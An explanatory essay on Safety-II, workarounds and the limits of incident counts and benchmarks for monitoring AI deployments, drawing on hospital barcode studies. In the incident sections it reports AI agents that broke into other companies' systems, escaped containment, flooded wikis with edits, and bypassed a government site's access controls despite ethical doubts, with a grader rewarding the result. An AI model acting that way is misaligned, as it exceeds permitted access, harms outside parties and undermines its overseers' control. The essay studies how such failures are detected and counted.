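# Monitoring AI deployments by studying workarounds as well as failures

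## What are Safety-II and workarounds?

A workaround is a practice that departs from the intended procedure to get past a real or perceived obstacle to the work. For example, many hospitals ask nurses to scan two barcodes before giving a drug, one on the package and one on the patient's wristband. According to the study protocol *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the scans are meant to guarantee the right patient, medication, dose, route and time. Suppose a wristband is too wet or torn to scan. The nurse has other patients waiting, so she scans a copy of the patient's barcode taped to the medication cart. The patient very likely gets the correct drug. But because the computer receives the same code the wristband would have given, the record shows an ordinary check even though no scan has confirmed the patient's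 identity.

This happens on more than one ward. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) quotes a 2008 study by Koppel and colleagues, who found copied patient barcodes on carts, scanners, doorjambs and nurses' belt rings. The nurse can be seen as a rule-breaker whose shortcut defeats a safety check, or as someone who has found that the wristbands get damaged when patients wear them and is keeping the medicines on time anyway. Safety-II is a school of safety management that takes the second view seriously without denying the first.

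### Safety-I and Safety-II

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel coined the names Safety-I and Safety-II. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on health care, defines Safety-I as the view that safety is a state in which "as few things as possible go wrong". Managers who hold this view wait for a failure or a recognised risk, look for the cause, and then remove it or put a barrier in its way. Safety-II defines safety as a system's ability to "function as required under varying conditions", so that as many everyday activities as possible turn out acceptably. Managers who hold this view study how ordinary work succeeds and support whatever makes it succeed.

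The change is motivated by how much attention goes to rare failures. If an activity fails once in 10,000 times, nearly all the reports, databases and specialist departments concern that failure rather than the 9,999 successes. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, EUROCONTROL's 2013 white paper on air traffic management, uses the same example and compares the two approaches roughly as follows.

| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
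| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right |
| When managers act | After an event, or once a risk looks unacceptable | Continuously, ahead of events |
| People at work | Mainly a liability or hazard | A resource that gives the system its flexibility |
| Accident investigation | Identify the causes of the failure | Understand how the work usually goes right, then explain the exception |
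| Risk assessment | Identify causes and contributing factors | Find the conditions in which variation becomes hard to control |

The table rests on the claim that success and failure both come from the same everyday adjustments, and most of Safety-II depends on that claim. People rarely have all the time, staff, materials and information that the procedure requires, so they adjust what they do. Hollnagel (2017), in slides for a talk on clinical work, adds that limited resources make these adjustments approximate. They are usually good enough, but occasionally one is not, or several combine badly. In Safety-I, as Hollnagel and colleagues describe it, success and failure have different causes. Work succeeds when equipment functions and people follow the procedure, and it fails when something breaks or somebody deviates.

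The barcode on the cart fits the pattern. It works whenever the right patient is in the right bed, and it would fail on the night when two carts change places. An investigator who found the label only after that night would probably call it the cause, and might never learn that it had kept the ward running for months. This is why the advice is to study the practice while it still works.

A practice that precedes both good and bad outcomes may still be harmful, because errors may be more common with it than without it. Both white papers recommend combining Safety-II with Safety-I, so accident investigations would continue. Deutsch, Van and Mossburg (2022), in *Resilient Healthcare and the Safety-I and Safety-II Frameworks*, also call the two approaches complementary, and accept that rigid protocols may suit care in which best practice is well established and resources are stable. "Safety-I"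 is Hollnagel's label for other people's approach to safety, and Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that it bears little or no resemblance to the safety engineering that engineers have practised for at least 70 years.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Work-as-imagined is work as designers and managers assume it is done and as written procedures describe it. Work-as-done is what people actually do. In the barcode case, work-as-imagined is that the wristband is legible and that, if it isn't, the nurse has time to deal with it.

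The gap between the intended procedure and what people do can be wide even when the procedure is simple. *I know I shouldn't but …* studied nurses using an electronic medication system. Nurses were supposed to take the record to the bedside on a wheeled workstation, but some left it in the corridor and memorised the medications or the details that identified the patient.

Hollnagel and colleagues argue that a complete procedure would need a complete description of the system, which nobody has for a hospital. People know only partly how a hospital functions, and it is likely to change before anyone has finished describing it. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an emergency department whose work instructions assume enough capacity to meet demand. In practice, the number of ambulances and the number of free beds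 elsewhere in the hospital vary. Clinicians cope by ordering tests early, switching between patients while they wait for results, or taking over extra space such as an assessment unit. The instructions could list these options, but their writers could hardly know in advance which one would suit a particular evening.

Longer procedures also take longer to consult, which leaves less time for the work itself. Hollnagel and colleagues note that a guideline on headache or asthma can run to fifty pages or more, and that some public health systems have over 2,000 policies technically in force. Staff who consulted all these documents for every patient would have almost no time left for care.

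This reasoning applies more in some fields than in others, and the white papers don't fully agree on which. Hollnagel and colleagues count aviation among the well-engineered systems that need little adjustment, and contrast it with health care. EUROCONTROL describes air traffic management as so intractable that nobody can prescribe the work in detail except in trivial situations. The two may be thinking of different parts of aviation. Either way, the size of the gap between imagined and actual work has to be established case by case and can't be derived from a general theory of complex systems.

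### Where the ideas came from

Safety-II grew out of resilience engineering, the branch of safety science that studies how organisations and people cope with surprise and change. *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management* (Patriarca, 2021) traces the field to October 2004, when a group of experienced researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, to reconsider what "risk" and "safety" mean in modern work. Sidney Dekker wrote up the discussion, and Hollnagel and David Woods edited the 2006 book that followed with Nancy Leveson, who later criticised Safety-II. Woods went on to study how adaptive systems break down, for example when a surge in demand exhausts their capacity to adapt, or when adaptations that make sense locally work against each other. Richard Cook distinguished two tasks that the name "resilience engineering" tends to blur. One is using the resilience a system already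 has, as a doctor does when setting a broken bone, and the other is changing the system so that it has more, as an osteoporosis drug does. Hollnagel later introduced the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II to distinguish the older perspective from the newer one.

Resilience, in this literature, is something a system does, and Hollnagel breaks it down into four abilities. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate them with a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic:

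- **Monitor:** keep track of how many COVID-19 patients are coming in and how many staff are off sick.
- **Respond:** change the staff schedules and move non-urgent services out of the hospital to free capacity.
- **Anticipate:** predict what the expected rise in infections will do to that capacity over the longer term.
- **Learn:** after a wave has passed, work out which measures helped and why, and plan the next response accordingly.

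A workaround such as the cart label can be part of a response, but the hospital may not learn from it. As long as the label works and nobody mentions it, the people who buy the wristbands have no reason to change them.

### What counts as a workaround

Researchers use the word "workaround" loosely. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies of workarounds and found that only 17 defined the term. The existing definitions differ in ways that matter for counting workarounds.

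Kobayashi and colleagues gave the shortest of the widely used definitions of workarounds in 2005: "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". This covers the nurse with the torn wristband. Alter objects that some workarounds aren't temporary, like the label that stays on the cart for two years, and that some don't handle exceptions, as when wristbands fail so often that failure is the normal workflow.

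Debono and colleagues define a workaround as a behaviour, observed or described, that may differ from the procedure the organisation prescribed or intended. The behaviour must also get round or temporarily fix a hindrance, "evident or perceived", in order to reach a goal or reach it more readily. The definition covers a nurse who wrongly believes that the scanner is broken, because the hindrance need only be perceived, and a nurse whose scanner works but is slow, because the workaround need only make the goal easier to reach.

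Alter defines workarounds much more broadly, as any goal-driven adaptation, improvisation or other change to an existing way of working that people make to overcome, bypass or reduce the effect of an obstacle. The obstacle may be a faulty device, an established practice or a manager's expectation, and the goal may be the organisation's or purely personal. Alter says explicitly that a workaround may be ethical, questionable or fraudulent.

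Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, think this is too broad. They compared definitions and examples across 84 papers on information systems and looked for what the examples had in common. In their narrower definition, the designed path to a goal is blocked, and the person takes another path to the same goal, leaving the block in place. Workarounds differ from similar behaviours mainly in that the goal stays the same.

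Alter agrees with Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk that a workaround requires intent. A slip, such as a nurse accidentally scanning the wrong patient's wristband, is therefore not a workaround.

Researchers disagree about whether sabotage counts as a workaround. Alter excludes sabotage by outsiders, but an earlier study of resistance to workplace computers included an employee who disabled the office PC with viruses from a child's machine. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk reject this example because no designed path leads to a broken computer. They also exclude malicious or improper use, such as hospital employees looking up a congresswoman's medical records out of curiosity. Those employees bypassed a privacy safeguard, but the system offered no approved way to get what they wanted. Debono and colleagues likewise excluded intentionally malicious violations from their review.

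Definitions differ on whether uses that the designer never considered are workarounds. A definition from 1986, which Alter also quotes, counts any intentional use of computing "in ways for which it was not designed". By that definition, a person who keeps recipes in accounting software is working around it, even though nothing stood in the way. The later definitions require an obstacle, so they exclude the recipes. They still include a case from Alter's collection in which an employee typed credit card payments into a field meant for a statistical code. The designer had not foreseen that use either, but the employee was trying to do the job the system was for and saw no proper place to enter the payment.

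The narrower reading is more helpful for studying how well a system fits its use. When someone wants the outcome the designer intended for them but takes another route, there is something to learn about the designed route. A hospital can learn about its access controls from a snooper's route through the records, but very little about how well its software fits medical work. The drawback of the narrow reading is that it depends on intent, which is seldom clear from a computer record of what a person did.

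It also leaves open whether anyone should remove the obstacle. Some obstacles are flaws, such as software that does not match the work. Others are deliberate. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk give the example of hospital medication systems, which are often slower than the practices they replace. Hospitals accept the delay because the checks can reduce errors. Debono and colleagues conclude that workarounds make patient care possible in some settings and put it at risk in others.

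### From hospital carts to AI systems

An AI assistant answers questions, drafts text or gives advice, and leaves the action to a person. An AI agent also takes actions. If a programmer asks it to fix a software bug, for example, it can open the files, change them and run commands to test the result. Many agents stop before certain actions, such as deleting a file, and show a permission prompt that asks the person to approve or refuse. Like the wristband scan, the prompt is a check that interrupts the work. A person who approves without reading can leave the same "yes" in the record as one who reads every line.

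Evidence about how such systems perform usually comes from incidents and benchmarks. An incident is a harm or near miss that someone noticed and recorded. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

Workarounds can escape both. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an insider's account of one at a university. Non-technical staff were meant to ask Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, plain-language questions about spending from a staff development fund. The full transaction log, which would have grown past 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, was too large for the model to process at once, so an employee wrote a program that joined and summarised the data into smaller report files for the assistant. This worked, but the official system now depended on an unofficial one, built in private and outside the university's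 normal governance.

This is one person's story, and it cannot show how common such arrangements are. But the workaround revealed that the university's data did not fit, and roughly what was missing. Nobody was harmed, so there was no incident to record, and a benchmark score for the underlying model would not have revealed the problem. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory recommends that hospitals treat workarounds as evidence of flaws in their systems and use them to guide redesign. The proposal for AI is to treat workarounds as data about where a system does not fit its use. A company would look for places where people work around its agents and assistants, and find out what they were trying to do and what stood in the way, before deciding whether to remove the obstacle or the workaround.

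## What do incident counts and benchmarks leave out?

An event involving an AI system has to get through several steps before it appears in an incident count. Someone has to notice that something went wrong and connect it to the AI, rather than to a careless colleague or a bad spreadsheet. Then someone has to report it, whoever keeps the records has to accept that it meets their definition, and someone has to publish it. Each step loses some events, and the losses compound. The round numbers below are invented.

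| Step | Share that passes | Events remaining, from 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed | 50% | 500 |
| Attributed to the AI | 40% | 200 |
| Reported | 25% | 50 |
| Accepted | 60% | 30 |
| Published | 50% | 15 |

Only 1.5% of the events reach the public, although no single step loses more than three quarters of them. If the company made its reporting form easier to use and the share reported rose from 25% to 50%, the published count would double to 30, even though the AI hadn't changed. Someone who had only the counts might conclude that the AI had become twice as dangerous.

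The steps also favour some kinds of event over others. If an agent deletes a customer database, people will probably notice, complain and write about it. An employee who corrects the same mistake in an assistant's summary every morning is unlikely to think of it as an event. Most successful workarounds go unreported for this reason, since they prevent the harm that somebody would have reported.

OpenAI has had trouble at several of these steps. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four cases of agent misbehaviour in June, three of which OpenAI did not learn of until August or September. The company also offers its customers automated monitoring of agents, but warns in *Misalignment monitoring* that the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

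A company can also know about an event and not publish it. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. The public heard about it because outside researchers documented the edits. It also isn't clear that a regulator would have accepted a report. The European reporting code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agent posts doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

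What an incident count leaves out depends partly on the design of the reporting system. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven dimensions on which these systems differ, including who submits reports, which types of incident they cover, and whether they count events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Two systems that differ on these dimensions will get different counts from the same events.

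### How much do hospitals miss?

Nobody knows the real losses at each step for AI, because measuring them would require an independent list of everything that went wrong. In health care, such lists exist for some samples of patients. Reviewers for the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined the medical records of 770 patients discharged in October 2018. All were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The reviewers found 299 harm events. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured these events, and got answers about 266.

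HHS OIG published the results in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* and a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events and missed 49%. HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured the remaining 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, and they reported 5. The unreported cases included two events that contributed to patients' deaths. In one, a patient with dying intestinal tissue had waited five days for surgery, and the hospital's staff could not confirm whether they had reported it.

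Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture events that caused severe harm than events that caused temporary harm. Hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events that had enough information to judge, and 11 of those 17 led to changes such as staff training or closer monitoring.

Hospitals mostly explained the missing events by their definition of harm. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and described them as known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's underlying disease, and 16% did not meet the hospital's criteria for reporting. These are the hospitals' own explanations, and it is easier to tell an inspector that staff did not recognize harm than that they kept quiet about it. *Strategies and tools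 to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) links under-reporting in health care to a culture of blame and poor communication about errors.

HHS OIG found in 2012 that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, but the drop to 49% may overstate the improvement. If hospitals also missed all the events that HHS OIG couldn't classify, the newer figure would be 65%. The 2012 figure covers only incident reporting systems, while the newer one also counts events as caught if other surveillance systems picked them up.

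These percentages come from hospitals, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for AI. But the method of checking staff reports against a separate review of the records does carry over. AI companies are well placed to try it because they have detailed logs of what their agents did. AiNews reports that OpenAI's automated review of its internal coding agents found every incident that staff had reported, and others that they had not.

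### Counts without a denominator

The record review also produced a true rate. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) found that 25% of the Medicare patients had suffered harm during their stay. Calculating that rate required the total number of patients as well as the number harmed. Public lists of AI incidents don't include the total number of times people used AI, so they provide only the numerator.

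The AI Incident Database is a public collection to which anyone can submit an incident with supporting sources, usually news stories, for editors to review. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) collected everything in it up to November 2025, a total of 1,256 incidents from 6,163 news reports. They classified 286 of the incidents, or 23%, as having happened at work. The share among all AI incidents could be different, since journalists may be more interested in some settings than others. Submissions have also increased over the years, possibly because AI causes more harm, more people use it, or more people know about the database.

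It isn't always clear what one entry in an incident count represents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles. Two entries, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), are dated three days apart and seem to overlap. Both concern OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into an account at the cloud company Modal. A third, *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026), concerns a laboratory study with no reported harm, and the monitor lists it as a "hazard". A simple count of entries would combine possible duplicates with a laboratory study.

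Counts can also make the more open company look worse. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, searched public documents for incidents involving agents. Of the 24 in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and 3 came from an OpenAI blog post. METR could only include incidents that a company had described in enough detail, so these numbers don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

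By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misbehaviour on a page it created after the Hugging Face break-in that July. The count depends heavily on the company's publishing policy. Six of the cases were the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found further traces of the agents, including close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

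The published count of 19 cases can't be converted to a rate without the number of agent runs. To use two made-up totals, the rate would be 190 per million if there were 100,000 runs, but about 2 per million if there were 10 million. Most of the cases happened in May or June, but this doesn't show that the agents behaved better afterwards. OpenAI often took months to discover a case, so by October it may not yet have found many of those from August and September. It also tightened its controls in response to the incidents, so there may also have been a real improvement.

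### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose a company does know its denominator. It has run an agent for n sessions and has seen no failures. Let p be the chance that a session fails, and assume that the sessions are independent. The chance of getting n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

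(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 3,000 sessions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about one per 1,000 sessions. Even that rate isn't ruled out, because an agent that failed once per 1,000 sessions on average would get through 3,000 without a failure about one time in 20. An agent that failed once per 2,000 sessions would do so more than one time in five, and if people ran it a million times a day, it would fail about 500 times a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company would need about three million sessions without a failure.

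The calculation also assumes that the company would have noticed a failure. If it notices only one in ten, the clean record limits the rate of noticed failures, p/10, to 3/n. The limit on p is then 30/n, or one in 100 after 3,000 sessions. The sessions are probably not independent either, and 3,000 of them by one team on the same code may be a poor guide to what happens when another team uses the agent for something else.

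In *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001), the safety researcher René Amalberti argued that minor incidents, though more common than serious ones, become less useful for predicting them as a system becomes very safe. In a less safe system, the faults behind minor incidents are often the same ones that cause accidents, so fixing them helps. In a very safe system such as commercial aviation, people have already fixed most of those faults. The remaining accidents tend to come from unusual combinations of factors, none of which would cause even a serious incident alone, so incident reports give little warning of these accidents.

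AI agents are nowhere near that safe. Incident reports work well for fairly obvious problems, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. Amalberti's argument will matter more if agents become extremely reliable.

It is also unclear whether a lack of warning is what causes disasters. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) agree that accidents can happen while every component works as specified, but they reject the idea that disasters such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger were freak accidents. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, and the organisation did not act on it. More incident reports might not have helped.

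### What happens when people use the model?

Benchmarks avoid several of these problems. The number of questions is known, the scoring program marks every answer, and nobody has to decide whether to report a failure. But most benchmarks test the AI by itself. Kroll and colleagues treat such results as properties of a component, which are necessary for responsible design but do not establish that the whole system is safe.

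Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference this can make. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI behind chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could consult a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search. Each group produced 600 responses.

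When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming at least one relevant condition.

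Some of the loss happened because users gave only part of the relevant information in their opening message, as they did in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, well below their performance when tested alone. Users then often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

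In Safety-II terms, the benchmark tests work-as-imagined, where the model receives a complete description of the case and somebody acts on the answer. Bean and colleagues checked whether benchmark scores predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. They selected 236 exam questions about the same conditions and found several cases in which a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. When other language models played the patient in place of the human participants, they identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, but their scores for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

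The participants were not ill, and a person with a frightening headache might try harder or think less clearly. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones do much better on exams. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that a Gemini model got 97.4% on US medical licensing questions. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing symptoms, but exam questions that provide all the necessary information don't test this. The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well people do with current models, but the reason for testing people and models together still applies.

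A benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested, without human participants, how models judge the urgency of a medical case, and attributed part of their apparent failure to the question format.

Short benchmarks may also miss behaviour that appears only when a model pursues long-term goals or interacts with someone repeatedly, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI writes more broadly that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, even after extensive testing. The people using the model may also change over time.

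### When a person stops checking

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators judged current models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour argues that a model this accurate could still make a laboratory safer if it works alongside a person. If the person catches 80% of hazards, the AI catches 70%, and their mistakes are independent, then 6% of hazards get past both (0.20 × 0.30), compared with 20% for the person alone.

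The same arithmetic shows what happens when the person pays less attention. Radpour gives the example of a tired person on a night shift who catches 50%. The last row below adds a person who has come to rely on the AI and almost stopped checking.

| Person catches | AI catches | Hazards that get past both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | No AI | 20% |
| 80% | 70% | 6% |
| 50% | 70% | 15% |
| 5% | 70% | 28.5% |

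If the person catches only 5% of hazards, 28.5% get through, compared with 20% if the laboratory had never installed the AI and the person had kept checking. The two rates are equal when the person catches one third of hazards, because two thirds of the 30% that the AI misses is 20%. The AI's accuracy is 70% in every row that includes it, so no test of the AI alone could show whether 6% or 28.5% of hazards get through. That would require measuring the person's checking, for instance by studying how carefully programmers review what a coding agent asks to do.

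These figures depend on the person and the AI making independent mistakes. If the person catches 80% of hazards and the AI catches 70%, the share that gets through could be anywhere from 20%, if the AI catches only hazards the person would have caught anyway, to zero, if it catches everything the person misses. Radpour considers correlated errors the most dangerous case, particularly when people accept the AI's incorrect answers without question.

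### What counts and benchmarks do well

Incident reports create accountability, which studies of everyday work usually don't. HHS OIG lists accountability as a purpose of external reporting, along with raising awareness and helping others learn. A hospital that must report a death to the state has to answer for it to someone outside the hospital. HHS OIG also found that many hospitals failed to report, but it could identify those failures only because a rule specified what the hospitals should have done.

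Benchmarks are useful for comparisons over time. If two models attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, a difference in their scores is evidence of a difference between the models. That evidence is hard to get from everyday use, where the tasks and users keep changing. Counts and rates can support these comparisons too, but only if the collection method stays the same. HHS OIG found that 27% of Medicare patients suffered harm in its 2010 study and 25% in its 2022 study, but its *Adverse Events* (2025) warns that changes in methods and in the patient population rule out a direct comparison.

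One well-documented case of a severe event can be valuable even if nobody knows how often such events happen, because it proves that they are possible. In one case Forlini describes, an OpenAI agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead. An automated grader then marked some of the resulting answers as correct, so training may have been rewarding the behaviour. In response to this and other incidents, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring.

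## How do researchers find workarounds?

People seldom report workarounds that succeed, so researchers have to look for them. They can watch people work, interview them, search machine records, or go through a procedure step by step and ask where someone might depart from it. Each method misses workarounds that another finds. A study of barcode scanning in hospitals provides the best evidence of how much they miss, because it combined several methods and listed which ones had found each workaround.

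### Combining five methods in hospitals

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. One was an academic hospital in the Midwest, and the other four belonged to a single East Coast health system. The researchers started separately at their own sites and began working together when they realised they were seeing the same thing. They identified 15 types of workaround.

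| Method | What the researchers used | Workarounds found, out of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | 62 structured observations and shadowing of 31 nurses, at two hospitals | 13 |
| Failure-modes analysis | A staff team's list of ways the medication process could fail, at the Midwestern hospital | 13 |
| Staff meetings | Discussions of the barcode system, medication safety and cases that had gone badly | 10 |
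| Interviews | 29 nurses, plus pharmacists, managers and IT staff | 6 |
| Override logs | One month of computer records from the four East Coast hospitals | 3 |

The researchers didn't use every method at every hospital, so the counts partly reflect where they used each one.

In a failure-modes analysis, people who know a process map its steps and ask how and why each step could fail, and what would then happen to the patient. The team at the Midwestern hospital included nurses, pharmacists, physicians and industrial engineers. They listed 202 possible failures, 92 of which involved the barcode system.

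In seven of the 15 workarounds, nurses skip a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband before giving a drug. In another, they do steps in the wrong order, recording that a patient has taken a drug before the patient takes it. In the remaining seven, they change a step or add a new one, such as scanning copied wristbands, scanning one package several times instead of each package in the dose, or muting alarms that might disturb patients.

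Koppel and colleagues also identified 31 probable causes of workarounds. Some patients chewed their wristbands. Some medication barcodes were unreadable because somebody had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them. In one group of hospitals, staff had seen batteries fail, so they kept them charging continually. This made the batteries fail sooner, until the hospitals replaced them in every machine. Each cause could lead to several workarounds. The researchers linked giving a drug without scanning its package to 19 causes, so fixing only the batteries would not stop nurses from skipping the scan.

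### What did each method miss?

Researchers learned only through observation that nurses sometimes took the scanner into a patient's room and left its computer cart in the hallway, because the cart was too big for the room or was plugged in outside. If a nurse then scanned the wrong patient, she couldn't see the warning on the cart's screen. Nurses may not have thought to mention this in interviews, since they were scanning both barcodes as the rules required.

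Only the failure-modes analysis found nurses giving a dose without first verifying a change to the order. This is hard to spot at the bedside because an observer may not know that a doctor changed the order. The observers also missed doctors not checking the electronic medication record, a workaround that came up in interviews, meetings and the failure-modes analysis. Together, observation and the failure-modes analysis would have found all 15 workarounds. But a failure-modes analysis depends on what its participants know and are willing to say, and it doesn't measure how often each workaround happens.

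The logs covered far more work than anyone could watch. In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals recorded 307,698 medication administrations. In 31,772 of them (10.3%), they overrode the system and gave a reason that the researchers could classify. But the logs provided evidence of only three types of workaround: not scanning the patient, not scanning the medication, and recording a full dose after giving part of one. The system logs an override when a nurse records a drug without a matching scan, so scanning a copied wristband, which produces a match, leaves no override in the log.

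Koppel and colleagues caution that the override data are staff explanations and don't directly measure how common any workaround or cause is, so the 10.3% isn't the rate of workarounds either. Some overrides were sensible responses to a mismatch, such as when the pharmacy had sent two 20 mg tablets and the scanner would accept only a single 40 mg one. The explanations were also vague for 24,620 overrides, about three quarters of the total, where the nurse reported a scanning failure without specifying whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

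The logs were more useful for deciding where to look next. They contained rare reasons for workarounds that an observer would have seen only by luck, such as a patient too agitated to scan. The researchers used them to guide further observations and interviews at the same hospitals. Researchers can also use logs to see when a check works. Over a later 12 months, the four hospitals recorded 23,828 mismatches after which the nurse apparently changed the drug or the patient instead of overriding the alert.

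The list of 15 workarounds is probably incomplete, even though the researchers used five methods. They checked each candidate against hospital policy, and some workarounds may not have counted because they had already become accepted as best practice.

### Asking employees about "shadow security"

Interviews found fewer than half of the barcode workarounds, but they are a good way to learn what people are trying to achieve. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company about its computer security rules. Earlier research had mostly assumed that employees either comply or don't. The interviews showed a third response, which the researchers named shadow security. An employee who cares about security, but thinks they can't follow the official rule and still get their work done, devises a substitute.

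Thirty-seven employees wrote down the passwords for accounts they rarely used, then took some step to protect the paper. Twelve kept copies of active files on their own computers because of problems with the company's remote connection. Thirteen described people using a colleague's account because getting their own took so long. One new team member waited about four months for access and got it shortly before leaving. Another employee had learned to ask outside contacts to change a file's extension so that the company's filter would let it through.

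Kirlappos and colleagues argue that security staff should treat these substitutes as information about how to design better rules. All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said that they actively protected it. If that is right, another awareness campaign would mostly teach people what they already know. The substitutes are more informative because they show where a rule takes too much time, and often which risk the employee is still trying to control. One participant moved files on an unencrypted memory stick because this was quicker than following the policy, then deleted them from the stick. That person understood that the files shouldn't stay there, and an encrypted stick within easy reach would have protected them without slowing the work.

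The same example shows why a company shouldn't simply adopt what its employees do. Deleting a file from a memory stick doesn't stop an attacker from recovering it, and the researchers didn't know whether the employee was aware of this. They warn that shadow security often fails to manage the organisation's risks adequately and can give people a false sense of security. Line managers may not catch the problem. Many controlled access to data and advised their teams on security, but the three managers in the study said they had received no security training.

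The interviews are imperfect evidence of how common these practices are. The company advertised the study in an email newsletter, and the researchers scheduled the first 120 people who replied. People who volunteer to talk about security for 50 minutes may care about it more than their colleagues. The interviewers also asked about experiences with the company's policies and didn't press for confessions, so some participants may have shared user accounts without mentioning it. Kirlappos (2016), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, extended the work to a second organisation, for a total of 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses.

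Participants probably spoke more freely because the company's chief information security officer promised that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said, and because the researchers reported only combined results to the company. Without the interviews, the company might have taken a lack of complaints as a sign that its security was working. Eight participants thought the company ignored the security concerns that employees raised, which gives employees little reason to raise more.

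### Watching ordinary flights

Airlines use a more standardised form of observation called the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). Flight Safety Foundation traces it to 1994, when University of Texas researchers observed 480 Delta Air Lines flights to find out whether crews were using their teamwork training. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to run a LOSA in *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), which the FAA still lists as active guidance.

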